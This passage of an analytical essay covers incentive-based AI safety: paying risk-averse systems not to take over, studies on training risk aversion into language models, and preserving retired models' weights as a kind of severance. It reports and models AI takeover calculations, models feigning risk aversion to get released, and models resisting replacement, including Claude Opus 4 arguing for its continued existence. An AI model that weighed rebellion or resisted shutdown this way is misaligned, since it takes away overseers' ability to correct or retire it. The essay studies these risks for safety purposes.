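A risk-averse system might also rebel to make its future more predictable. If it cares about the total number of paperclips in the world, cooperating leaves that number dependent on what people decide to do, while a successful takeover would remove the uncertainty. But a failed takeover would leave the uncertainty in place, which makes rebellion less attractive too. In Forethought's example, a successful rebellion yields 1,000 extra paperclips. The system would cooperate if paid enough for 392.95 paperclips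 when there is no uncertainty, and enough for 393.18 would suffice however large the uncertainty is. This result assumes that the uncertainty is the same whether the system cooperates or rebels and fails, and that payment is still more likely than a successful takeover.

Managers' behaviour suggests another worry, since some seem to have bought safety with their shareholders' money. Forethought points out that the system would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge funds face the same problem with traders, who dislike risking their own wealth, so they design salaries and bonuses to reward bolder trades with the fund's money. This could work for an AI system whose results are easy to measure. For work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, a developer might have to promise a bonus and pay it years later, once the quality of the work is clear. If the system discounts at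 10 percent a year, a five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633.

### Does the trained attitude carry over to high stakes?

Current models are much less risk-averse than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures a model's risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that the model would give up to receive a guaranteed amount instead. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium was about 5 percent at the lowest stakes and about 15 percent for gambles worth $10 million on average. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and had a premium of about 8 percent at $10 million. A system with the utility function above would trade an even chance of $20 million for about $69. If a model's premium stayed at 15 percent, it would give up an even chance of all resources only for more than 42 percent of them.

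Developers would have to train risk aversion into a system using small gambles, because they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to astronomically high ones. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose a safe "Cooperate" option in 2 percent of the high-stakes questions. The rate rose to about 70 percent after training on examples of risk-averse choices, to 52 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 39 percent when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran.

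A rise from 2 percent to 70 is impressive, considering that the stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. But the best models still chose wrongly in almost a third of cases, and one successful rebellion could cause a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The questions were also hypothetical, so the results measure stated choices rather than behavior.

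In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models risk aversion as part of their character. They wrote short first-person descriptions, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as though the description were always in front of them. They used open-ended situations for training and kept multiple-choice gambles for testing.

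The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely". The best versions of the two Qwen models trained with the new method made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, while models trained directly on gambles did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. On the two Gemma models, direct training did at least as well as the new method. The Qwen comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage because it uses the best of twelve descriptions for each model.

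The training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues recommend careful checks before anyone uses such descriptions as a safety measure.

No test of this kind can rule out a system that pretends to be risk-averse so that its developers will release it. Forethought hopes that developers can instil risk aversion before a system can deceive them, because the attitude is simple and seems quick to learn. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o began making risk-averse choices after a single pass through 32 examples. This suggests that risk aversion is easy to instil, but later training may remove it just as easily.

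### Preserving retired models

A developer can also change what happens to a system after its replacement. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model again. Anthropic made the promise partly because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests in which they faced replacement.

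Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses about its retirement were generally neutral, but they included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for users.

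Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. In its interview, the model asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", so the company gave it a newsletter. Staff planned to review its weekly essays but not edit them, and to block one only in exceptional cases.

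Anthropic has not promised the same treatment to every model, because keeping each additional model available costs money. Storing a model costs much less, so storage is more certain than continued use.

### Does preservation work like severance?

Severance pay makes dismissal less bad for a manager, and storage might do the same for an AI system. Suppose a system values continued operation at 1, storage at 0.6 and deletion at 0, and has an even chance of avoiding retirement if it resists. Without storage, resisting is worth 0.5 to it and accepting is worth 0. If the developer will store it whether or not it resists, resisting is worth 0.8 and accepting 0.6. Storage therefore cuts the benefit of resisting from 0.5 to 0.2. That may be enough to make the system accept retirement if resisting has other drawbacks, such as a worse reputation with the people who decide whether to run it again.

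If the developer stored only systems that cooperated, accepting would still be worth 0.6 and resisting would be worth 0.5, so this system would accept. But a system that had already resisted would expect deletion whatever it did next, so the offer would give it no reason to stop resisting. The developer would also delete the models that safety researchers most need to study. Anthropic's promise covers all its publicly released models, so a model would not lose storage by misbehaving.

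What storage is worth also depends on why the system objects to removal.

| What the system objects to | Would storing its weights help? | What might help more |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yes, for as long as the weights are safe | Copies held by an independent body |
| No longer running | Only if somebody is likely to run it again | Continued access, as for Claude Opus 3 |
| Leaving a task unfinished | No | A successor that will finish the task |
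| A successor with different values | No | A say in how developers train the successor |
| Losing its post, whatever happens afterwards | No | Nothing that it receives after removal |

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values. The company records a retiring model's preferences about later models, but a record alone would not satisfy a model that cared mainly about its successor's values.

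Storage is also less useful to a system than severance is to a manager. A manager can spend her money as soon as she leaves, but a stored system can do nothing until someone restarts it. To use a payment, it would have to spend the money before retirement or trust someone else to spend it afterwards. Anthropic says it is exploring giving retired models some means of pursuing their interests, which would bring preservation closer to severance.

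Neither of Anthropic's announcements reports a test of whether the promises change what models do. Claude Opus 3 described itself as "at peace with my own retirement", but Anthropic warns that a model's answers may depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company. Researchers could test the promises by placing models in the replacement scenarios where they have misbehaved and telling only some of them that their weights will be preserved. Google DeepMind's shutdown test would be less informative here because Gemini 2.5 Pro already complied every time under clear instructions, even when it expected to be wiped.

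Promises to retired models may matter mainly because they create trust. The payment proposal works only if systems think that payment is more likely than successful resistance, and future models may learn from public records whether developers kept their word to earlier ones. Some critics would still treat payment only as a fallback for systems that turn out misaligned, and would prioritise training systems that don't want to resist. Forethought proposes a similar role for payment, as an additional defence alongside other safety measures.
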